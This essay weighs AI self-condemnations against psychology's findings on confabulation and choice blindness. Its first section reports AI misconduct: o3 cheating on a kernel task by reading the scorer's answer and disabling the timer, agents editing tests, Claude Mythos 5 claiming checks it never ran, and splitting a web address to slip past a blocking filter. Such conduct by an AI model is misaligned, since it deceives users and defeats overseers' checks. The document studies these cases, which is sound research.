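# Human rationalization and confabulated self-judgment as an analogy for AI self-reports

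## What is inferred when an AI says its own action was wrong?

A self-report is a statement by a person or an AI model about its own states, reasons or conduct. When a model cheats on a task and then says that the cheating was wrong, or was not what the user wanted, its self-report is a self-condemnation. Some AI safety researchers treat self-condemnations as evidence that the model already knew the action was wrong when it acted. Psychologists have studied a similar inference about people for decades and found that a person can sincerely give a made-up account of their past conduct. These findings are a reason to examine the inference about AI closely, although models differ from people in ways that limit the comparison.

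### The o3 case

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and behavior of advanced AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring program computed the correct answer first, then compared the kernel's output with it. o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for that answer and returned it. The code also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. A comment in the code says that if the reference answer is visible, "we simply return it".

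METR took the first cheating plan in its post and asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was in line with what users wanted.

METR concluded that models like o3 understand what users want and disavow cheating when asked, but cheat anyway, apparently because their goals differ from the user's. On many tasks, METR wrote, o3 "seems perfectly aware that it's cheating". METR contrasted such models with older systems, such as an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general idea of what people meant the game to be. METR allowed for one other explanation, that a model may see a test as a game in which odd solutions are part of the challenge.

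### How a model comes to give such an answer

o3 is a large language model, and such a model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in the text so far, known as its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the context, and the model computes again. The context holds the user's instructions, the output of any tools and whatever the model has already written. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before they answer or act: working text in which they consider the problem. The trace comes out token by token like everything else, so it is more text by the model and not a recording of the computation underneath.

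A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and how it talks about itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 says the aim of post-training is an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Because post-training also affects the model's self-reports, they are harder to interpret. In interviews for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the concern the model raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, given that training might have produced the positive answers.

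Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. This process gives rise to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, and METR interprets its cheating there as a habit carried over from training. METR adds that its tests probably resemble the settings where training rewards high scores more than those where training teaches a model to comply with users. A model could therefore learn to exploit scorers in one kind of setting and to disapprove of doing so in another, without the disapproval being active while it writes the exploit.

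When METR asked its question, o3's context already contained the task and the plan, so the model could answer "no" just by comparing them. Another model could have done the same. METR relied on this elsewhere when it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from a different company, read o3's runs and flag suspected cheating. Many flags were false, so people reviewed them by hand. A model's answer about its own act may also draw on internal states left over from the act, but we can't tell from the word "no" whether it did.

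### Three claims

"o3 knew it was cheating" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model, when shown the action, can classify it as going against what the user intended. It can mean that the model already represented the action that way while it was acting. Or it can mean that the model recognized this while acting and went ahead in spite of it.

Suppose the police show a driver a photograph of his car doing 60 in a 40 zone, and he agrees that he was going too fast. His agreement shows that he can read the photograph and knows the limit, but it leaves open whether he looked at the speedometer at the time and, if he did, whether he noticed his speed and kept driving that fast.

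o3's "no" answers directly establish classification and neither of the other claims. Asking 10 times does not change this. The repetition shows that the answer is stable, but all 10 answers concern one plan. Nor did o3 say that it had known anything. It said that the plan did not fit the user's intention, which was true, and the step from there to knowledge at the time of acting is the reader's.

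o3 defended its cheating on some tasks, which shows that it was not simply apologizing whenever someone questioned it. But the same pattern would appear if o3 judged each transcript afresh and found the cheating plain in some and arguable in others. On one task where the cheating was arguable, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers to a set of coding problems were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was not clear the attempt was really cheating.

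For some purposes, it is enough that a model can classify an action as wrong. A developer can have one model judge whether another has cheated, even if the judge knew nothing during the act. Classification is also enough to distinguish o3 from the CoastRunners system, which had no concept of what its designers wanted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), however, places incidents involving AI agents on a scale of overreach, defined by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and an admission after the fact cannot establish where an incident belongs on that scale.

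### Telling the model not to cheat

METR also had evidence that did not depend on asking o3 about itself. It added different instructions to the prompt for one task, optimizing a program for training language models. It ran o3 20 times on each version and counted how often the model's first response set out a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

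If o3 cheated only because it did not know that users object to cheating, an instruction placed in its context before it acted would have supplied that information and should have reduced the cheating. The cheating hardly dropped, which is good evidence against simple ignorance of the rule. Because the instruction came before the act, this is also better evidence about what o3 knew at the time than the 10 "no" answers are.

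This still does not show that o3 recognized its action as cheating before it acted. An instruction not to cheat does not define which actions count as cheating, and o3 could have had the rule in its context without applying it to the plan it was writing. A strong habit from training would give the same result whether or not the model represented the conflict between its plan and the rule.

A later experiment shows how strongly instructions can affect whether AI agents cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The prompt told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but also said that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, either by editing the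 tests or by writing a special case for the contradictory one. Two Claude models never cheated. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicts it, no agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes.

The models and tasks differ from METR's, so the two results do not contradict each other. METR's instructions forbade cheating in general, whereas this sentence told the agent which of two conflicting demands to obey. Its effect suggests that some of the cheating came from uncertainty about what the user wanted. Yet in 95% of episodes, the three models that cheated had recognized in their reasoning that a test and a specification disagreed, and they clearly disclosed this in only 27%. An agent can notice that disagreement and still think the user cares most about passing the tests, in which case it lacks prior recognition in the sense that matters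 here. The low rate of disclosure looks bad for the agents, but it does not prove prior recognition either.

### Self-condemnation in newer models

o3 dates from 2025, and newer models do not condemn themselves as consistently. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their behavior, they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Often they admitted the action and called it allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. It may also be a justification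 that the model produced only when asked. A denial is no better a guide to the earlier moment than a confession.

The closest recent parallel to o3 comes from Anthropic, which collected examples of failures from 886 uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 in its staff's ordinary work. In one, the model was helping a user look for bugs in a system that stores credentials. It opened a test session to see whether two stored credentials with the same name would collide, but ran nothing in it. It then reported that the system's choice between them was "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the model checked, found that the session was empty, and wrote that "indeterminate" had been "doing dishonest work in that sentence" because it implied an observation that nobody had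 made.

On its face this goes further than o3's "no", because nobody had asked the model about honesty, and "dishonest" normally implies that the speaker knew better. But the model condemned its wording only after the user doubted the claim and the model looked back at the session. A writer could produce that sentence after knowing all along that no test had run, or after choosing a confident word and not considering what was behind it until someone objected. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model told a user that a rebuilt report was verified end to end when it had never run the report. After the report failed, the model wrote that "the response claimed" a verification on too little evidence, which is how an outside reviewer would put it.

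### Evidence from the time of the act

To show that a model already recognized an action as wrong when it acted, researchers need evidence from the act itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of models that cheat at games, gives two reasons for considering the cheating deliberate. Models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning traces and dismiss legitimate moves before they cheat, and a model that has cheated once almost always does so again. The traces are decent evidence. The repetition is weaker evidence because it rules out accident but not misunderstanding, since a player who has misunderstood a rule will also break it every time.

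Reasoning traces are also often missing or uninformative. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no trace for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of cases. AISI did find cases in which a model considered in its trace whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Those cases come much closer to showing that a model recognized an action as wrong and took it anyway than anything o3 said afterwards.

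The action itself can also be revealing. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not catch, while its visible reasoning mentioned only checking whether the network was reachable. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions returned phrases about a trick to get past the filter, though Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. Even without the tool's output, there is little reason to split an address this way unless something in the model represents the filter as an obstacle.

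### Confabulation and rationalization

A model's self-condemnation could be inaccurate without being a lie. Confabulation is giving a made-up account of one's reasons, memories or states without knowing it is made up. Post hoc rationalization is justifying a choice afterward with reasons that did not cause it. If a model said "I knew this was wrong when I did it" but had not represented the action as wrong at the time, the statement would resemble a confabulation, though an unusual one because it makes the speaker look worse.

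Research on people is relevant because an experimenter can control what influences a person's choice and then compare it with the reasons the person gives. If sincere people can give wrong reasons confidently and fluently, then confidence and fluency do not make an account trustworthy, and there is no obvious reason to trust those qualities more in a language model.

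## Do people know why they did what they did?

Social scientists routinely ask people why they took a job, got divorced or bought a certain detergent, and most people have an answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that these answers seldom come from looking inward, because people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Introspective access lets a person report an internal state without relying on visible behavior. A person without it can still explain herself, but she has to work out the explanation much as a stranger would.

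### Stockings and detergent

In one experiment, interviewers posing as market researchers showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People favored the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried by the question. The experimenters found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to show that smell affects how people rate clothes.

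In another experiment, 81 male psychology students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and the experimenters expected the ocean and the moon to bring Tide to mind. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer, on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

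When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness, because the number of students who reported an influence had little to do with the number the pairs had actually influenced. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs could account for.

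Neither experiment proves that the stated reasons were false. If 10% of students say Tide without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, about half of the cued students who said Tide would have said it anyway, and some of them may well have thought of it because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Still, people left out an influence that mattered, and did not reliably report it even when asked about it.

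### The same answers from outsiders

If people do not observe the causes of their behavior, they must explain it some other way. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they rely on shared beliefs about what usually causes such behavior. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have considered why anyone enjoys a party, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. On this account, he will often be right because the usual cause is often the real one, but an outsider who shares his beliefs about parties should be right just as often.

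Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her intelligence, flexibility and sympathy for clients, and how much they liked her. Then they estimated how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked that person.

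For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated .94 with the facts' real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The observers did slightly better, at .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups' estimates also agreed closely, correlating at .77 to .99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that researchers should credit a person with awareness of an influence only if her report is more accurate than an outsider's.

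This is a sensible standard, but failing to meet it does not prove a lack of access. Everyone knows that a superb academic record makes an applicant look intelligent, so readers and observers would judge its effect equally well even if the readers had also noticed themselves being impressed. The readers' failures on the other ratings are stronger evidence, but each correlation covers only five facts and could easily be low by chance.

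Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, reanalyzed the experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. They also objected that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests, and that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a way that no result could refute. The last objection seems too harsh, since the thesis would be weakened if participants' reports were more accurate than observers'. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the 1977 review of earlier research was selective and that the data were unconvincing once they considered what participants might have thought the experimenters wanted.

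### Did the experimenters ask the right questions?

Other critics thought that Nisbett and Wilson had asked people for things they could not have known. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) used a model in which people hold what they are attending to in short-term memory and can put it into words at the time or shortly afterward. If people are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

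Many of the questions in the 1977 review could not be answered from memory. In one experiment, an interviewer asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average. They had not been comparing themselves with the average participant while they took the shocks, so they could not have remembered the answer. Other questions were about how people would have reacted if something had been different, or were asked too long after the event.

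People's self-reports were much more accurate under better conditions. Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated the rule they were following on each trial. Only 11 of 34,408 placements didn't match what the participant had said. Participants made each statement before placing the card, so it cannot have been a post hoc rationalization of the placement.

Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to judge a single report. People who have just solved a problem could say they used subgoals without remembering anything about how they solved it. If they immediately name specific subgoals that fit both the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain unless they remember. By this standard, "I knew it was wrong" is weak evidence on its own. If the person adds that she had read the rule that morning and picked a time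 when nobody would check, others can test those details.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) return to the stockings and argue that a fair test of awareness must ask people about whatever actually drove their decision, which position probably did not, at least not directly. People tended to examine the pairs from left to right. Suppose each of them preferred the current pair as long as it was no worse than the one before. With identical stockings, this rule always selects the rightmost pair, even though position isn't part of the rule. A shopper who followed it would be correct to say that she chose on quality and to deny that position influenced her. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to claim that Thursday unconsciously influenced that choice.

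The objection is a good one, but it relies on a decision rule that nobody asked the shoppers about. Even if they followed that rule, they were wrong to say that one pair was better, because none was. The experiment cannot show whether they believed this before they chose or only once the interviewer asked, because they would have given the same answer either way. Shoppers who picked the last pair because they thought it was finer reported their reason correctly and were wrong only about the stockings. Those who decided it was finer only after they had picked it were rationalizing.

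The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have tested whether people know the causes of their decision-making, when the proper target of introspection is the decision-making itself.

Newell and Shanks drew the much broader conclusion from their review that there is little convincing evidence of any unconscious influence on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that the review understated the evidence, and Newell and Shanks acknowledged in their response that several other commentators disagreed strongly and considered the review selective. Their point about the stockings does not depend on who is right.

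### When people report accurately

The best evidence that people sometimes know why they chose something comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterward, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given each attribute, then compared the estimates with the reports.

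The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

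The team then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard by comparing participants with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned a bonus for working out the weights correctly. The participants had no such bonus, yet their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants might have relied on general knowledge of their own tastes rather than introspection, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which makes that explanation less likely.

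The conditions in these studies favored accurate self-reports, because the attributes were listed in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. This is a reason not to trust an account just because the speaker seems to know himself well.

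Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices by 471 people, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. But each person made just 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations had shown that they needed a large number to estimate one person's weights. Some of the mismatch Farber found may therefore come from poor estimates of the weights.

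The results for homes do not really contradict those for stockings, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants were deliberately weighing, and people don't deliberately weigh a far-right position when choosing stockings. People can be good at reporting the considerations they used and still miss an influence they never considered.

### How the 1977 findings have held up

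The claim that people do no better than observers has held up worst. Besides the results from Morris and colleagues, Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own behavior better than observers did. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

The position effect is more believable because later research found that an item's place on a menu affects what diners order. But that research doesn't show that people are sincerely unaware of the effect. In the original stockings experiment, the evidence for that came from asking 52 people a few questions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that no research program was then continuing the 1977 work, despite its fame. They continued it with experiments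 that secretly swap the option a person has chosen.

### Split-brain patients

Critics can argue about what caused people's choices in the stocking study. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied patients for whom the experimenter knew the cause of an action and could keep that information from the part of the brain that produces speech. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. In most people, speech depends on the left half. A picture flashed to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right half, which mainly controls the left hand.

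In the most famous test, from the 1970s, the experimenters showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. When he picked matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, they flashed the command to walk to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that makes sense of what the person does.

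The psychologist Nick Chater uses this research to argue that all self-explanation works this way. He reasons in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* that the left hemisphere has no access to the source of the right hemisphere's action, so any plausible explanation it produces must be made up.

This strongly demonstrates that a person can confabulate a reason at once, without any sign of guessing. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the surgery removed the connection that would normally carry the information. We learn what people say when the information is missing, but not how often it is missing in an intact brain. The famous examples also come from only a handful of patients, and the separation may be less complete than in the classic account. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, whether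 something had appeared on either side of their visual field.

### Moral dumbfounding

People may also be sure of a moral judgment but unable to defend it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding in an unpublished manuscript from 2000. Interviewers told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most students said this was wrong. The interviewers then challenged their reasons by pointing out that pregnancy was very unlikely and that nobody had been harmed. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their judgment. They said they couldn't explain it and just knew it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterward.

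Edward Royzman and colleagues disputed this in 2015. In three studies, they found that most participants did not believe the story's assurance that the act was harmless. Someone who expects incest to harm the siblings has a good reason to condemn it, and an interviewer does not refute that reason by ruling it out. Cillian McHugh and colleagues reproduced dumbfounding in 2017, but how often it occurred depended heavily on which answers they counted.

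Even if Haidt was right, the students knew what their verdict was, though not where it came from. Some of them admitted they didn't know, which counts against the view that people always have an invented reason ready.

### Knowing what and knowing why

Nisbett and Wilson drew this distinction themselves. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they currently feel, that they know their own opinions and plans better than an observer does, and that they may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. They doubted only that people can observe the processes that produced these things. Chater goes much further and holds that we have no stable beliefs or desires to report. But his evidence comes from split-brain patients and from people who defend choices they never made, and in both cases people were explaining why they did something. It does not show that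 they would be equally wrong about what they had been thinking.

"I knew it was wrong" is a claim of prior recognition, meaning that the person had a certain thought at a certain time. "I did it because I was afraid of failing" is a claim about why the person acted. People often join the two, as in "I knew it was against the rules, but I was afraid of failing". The stockings and chicken shed studies are good reasons to be careful with the explanation about fear, but they give much less reason to doubt that the person knew the act was against the rules.

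That part has its own weakness, because it concerns the past, and people who know their present thoughts can still misremember earlier ones. Nisbett and Wilson's review gives an example. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it.

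Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. The students who had supported busing remembered having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of them reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

Control participants recalled their original opinions accurately, so people are not generally bad at remembering what they used to think. But students whose opinions had changed in the meantime attributed the new opinions to their earlier selves. Similarly, someone who sees that an act was wrong only after another person confronts him with it could sincerely remember having known all along.

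## What do people say when shown a choice they did not make?

Nisbett and Wilson could not prove that any one shopper in the stocking experiment had given a false reason. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall, Sverker Sikström and Andreas Olsson found a way to do this for individuals. They let a person choose between two options, secretly handed over the rejected one, and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the option they had rejected. The team named this effect choice blindness.

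### The face experiment

*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes a procedure in which an experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, had to explain the choice while looking at it. For a swap, the experimenter hid a card showing the other face behind each photograph, then slid over the hidden card instead of the chosen photograph, which he covered with his sleeve. The face was out of sight for about two seconds.

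The 120 participants each judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenters swapped the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The experimenters also used two sets of faces, which independent raters gave average similarity scores of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale where 10 meant very similar.

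Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including swaps they identified afterward, the total was at most 26%. Results were similar whether people had two seconds or five. People with unlimited time noticed more, but even with the less similar faces they caught no more than 27% of swaps as they happened. Detection was no better when the faces looked less alike, so mixing up similar faces is a poor explanation for the missed swaps.

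The team had already tested such swaps on a computer, with about 20 people in each experiment. Participants detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. In the experiment with men's faces, eye tracking confirmed that people looked at the pictures both while deciding and while explaining. Johansson and colleagues also describe a supermarket tasting stand where they switched the jams and teas that shoppers had picked. Even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers caught fewer than half of the switches. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, counts at least 60 studies that have reproduced choice blindness, on topics ranging from investments to police lineups.

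The explanations matter more for judging self-reports than the rest of the experiment does. One man, handed the photograph of a woman he had rejected, said he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other woman, and added, "I like earrings!" Only the woman he had rejected wore earrings. About 13% of the explanations for unnoticed swaps mentioned something that only the substituted face had, so those reasons cannot have produced the choice. About 11% described the face the person had really chosen. For instance, a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say she chose it because the woman was smiling. Most of the rest expressed little except uncertainty or gave reasons that could have applied to either woman, such as the shape of her face.

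People's explanations therefore sometimes reflected their original choice rather than the photograph they were holding, even though they had not noticed anything wrong.

### Can a listener tell the difference?

In the 2005 experiment, raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which trials were swapped. Their scores did not differ between swapped and unswapped trials, so these qualities would not have helped a listener recognize and discount invented reasons. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked further for differences, using explanations from 80 new participants. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of choices the participants had not made. About half of the explanations came from people the experimenter had encouraged to talk for up to a minute.

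The researchers compared explanations of real and swapped choices on more than 30 features, including hedges such as "I think", pauses, laughter, verb tense and the pronouns that liars tend to avoid. Only two features differed, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words for real choices and 7.8% for swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference would remain significant after the standard correction for making so many comparisons. Neither appeared in the 2005 explanations, but these were all short and so are a weak test of differences found only in long ones. The method was sensitive enough to find more than 20 differences between the explanations of men and women.

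A listener therefore cannot identify confabulation by hesitation or vagueness, or rule it out because an answer is detailed and confident. A difference in wording may still exist, and someone comparing many thousands of explanations might find it, but a person listening to a single account has no such collection to compare it with.

Johansson and colleagues raised a more radical possibility, that people also invent many of their reasons for choices they really made. The similarity in wording is consistent with this but could also arise without it. Whether or not they chose the face, participants are looking at it and saying what is attractive about it, so remembered and invented reasons could easily come out in the same words.

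Vogel and colleagues scanned 57 people while they silently explained their choices. Explanations of unnoticed swaps came with more activity in brain regions used to think about other people's minds and in regions associated with checking memories. Vogel takes this as support for the view that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret others. The extra activity might instead reflect the mismatch between the photograph and a memory of the real choice. On either interpretation, internal measurements could distinguish explanations that sound alike.

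### Reversed moral opinions

James Moore and Patrick Haggard, in a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues, suspected that people were easy to fool because they did not care much about the faces, and proposed moral decisions as a better test. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran such a test in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly changing the statements on a paper survey.

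Participants rated how much they agreed with moral statements on a scale of 1 to 9. The statements were general principles for some participants and issues that Swedes were debating at the time for others. A magic trick then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity could then appear to have agreed with the opposite. An experimenter went back over the survey with the participants and asked them to explain their ratings. The experimenter also restated the reversed position as a question, which gave the participant a clear chance to object.

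Participants immediately objected to about a third of the reversals of general principles and nearly half of those on current issues. They reported another 8% of the reversals of principles only when the experimenter asked about them afterward. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two changes, and participants often argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked. Even those who objected usually thought they had misread the statement the first time.

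People who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at catching the reversals. People did catch more reversals when they felt strongly about the particular statement, but they still accepted 31.3% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9. Politically active people caught more of the reversals on current issues, but this advantage did not appear in a later study of political opinions.

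This largely answers Moore and Haggard, since some people defended the opposite of a moral view they had just expressed in the strongest terms available. But the study tested opinions about general statements, which participants may have considered for only a few seconds, and remembering which box one ticked is different from remembering whether one lied to a friend.

### Later preferences

A swap can affect what people later say and choose. In one of the early computer experiments, Johansson and colleagues gave participants a surprise memory test, showing them all the pairs again and asking which option they had preferred the first time. People tended to name the option the swap had given them. In Vogel's experiments, people who missed a swap were also more likely to choose the substituted face when they saw the pair again.

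In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about some of their answers to political questions, such as whether all schoolchildren should get free help with their homework. Some participants only had to acknowledge the false answer, while others had to explain it. Those who accepted the feedback moved toward the false answer and were still closer to it a week later. The shift was much larger among those who had given reasons. Their opinions did not change significantly on statements where the feedback was accurate.

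Asking people to explain themselves can change the attitude they are explaining. If people are asked repeatedly why they did something, their answers may become more consistent each time, partly because they have come to believe their earlier ones.

### Wrong about the choice, or a new choice?

Philosophers disagree about what people get wrong in these experiments. On the "choice error" reading, a woman who defends the swapped photograph still prefers the first face and is mistaken about which one she chose. On the "choice change" reading, she came to prefer the second face when she accepted the photograph as her choice. She then gives honest reasons for her current preference, but wrongly thinks she has held it all along.

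The lasting effects are evidence for choice change in at least some cases. If people keep choosing the substituted face, it is odd to insist that they don't really prefer it. Outside the laboratory, we usually believe what people say they like, even if they liked something else earlier.

But a later choice does not show when the preference changed. A person might at first defend a face she does not prefer, then come to prefer it because she defended it. This would fit with the political study, in which explaining a false answer had more effect than acknowledging it. A change in preference also does not easily explain why people holding a solemn face praised a smile, since even if their preferences had changed, their reasons still came from the face they had first chosen.

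The dispute matters less for self-reports about the past. "I prefer this face" could be true on one reading and false on the other, but "I chose this face because of the earrings" is false on both, because the person chose a different face.

### Did some people notice and say nothing?

Moore and Haggard also suggested that some participants suspected a swap but were unwilling to tell the experimenter. If so, these participants' explanations were a kind of politeness rather than confabulation.

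There is good evidence that people hiding their suspicions is not the main explanation. After the face experiment, the researchers described a study with secret swaps to the participants who had not noticed any, and 84% said they would notice such a swap. It would be strange for people who had hidden their suspicions to then make this claim. Many were also surprised or even disbelieving when they learned that their own choices had been swapped. Vogel adds that people who are more compliant, or more eager to make a good impression, do not miss more swaps. In another study, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but hardly changed when they missed one.

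Vogel and colleagues ran a face experiment online with 200 people and told half of them that some of the photographs would be wrong and that they should try to catch them. This gave those participants no reason to keep quiet about a swap they noticed, but they still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% among those who had no warning.

However, the warning more than halved the misses, so many people who are fooled without one could have caught the swap if they had been checking. Memory tests support this, since people recognize pictures from these experiments with about 84% accuracy. Without a warning, people were also less likely to notice their first swap if it came later, perhaps because a run of correct photographs had taught them to trust the experimenter. Some of the misses that look like ignorance of one's own choice therefore come from reasonably assuming that nobody has tampered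 with it.

People might also register a swap without becoming aware of it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* calls this "unconscious detection of self-deception" in its subtitle. One possible sign of it is that participants in the 2005 study questioned their own choice more often after a swap, as in "Why did I choose her? She looks very masculine!" But only about 5% of the explanations for swapped choices did this.

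About half of the detections in 2005 came only in the interview afterward. Only one of these came when the experimenters asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd. The others came as the questions became more pointed, or after the experimenters had explained the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something had to pick out the swapped photographs from the ones they had received. Someone who picked correctly may have been suspicious at the time, or may have realized only on seeing the photograph again that he would never have chosen it. Johansson and colleagues counted such cases as detections to avoid underestimating how much people noticed. These cases are ambiguous evidence of what a person recognized during the trial, in the same way that "I knew it was wrong" is.

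### Help with remembering

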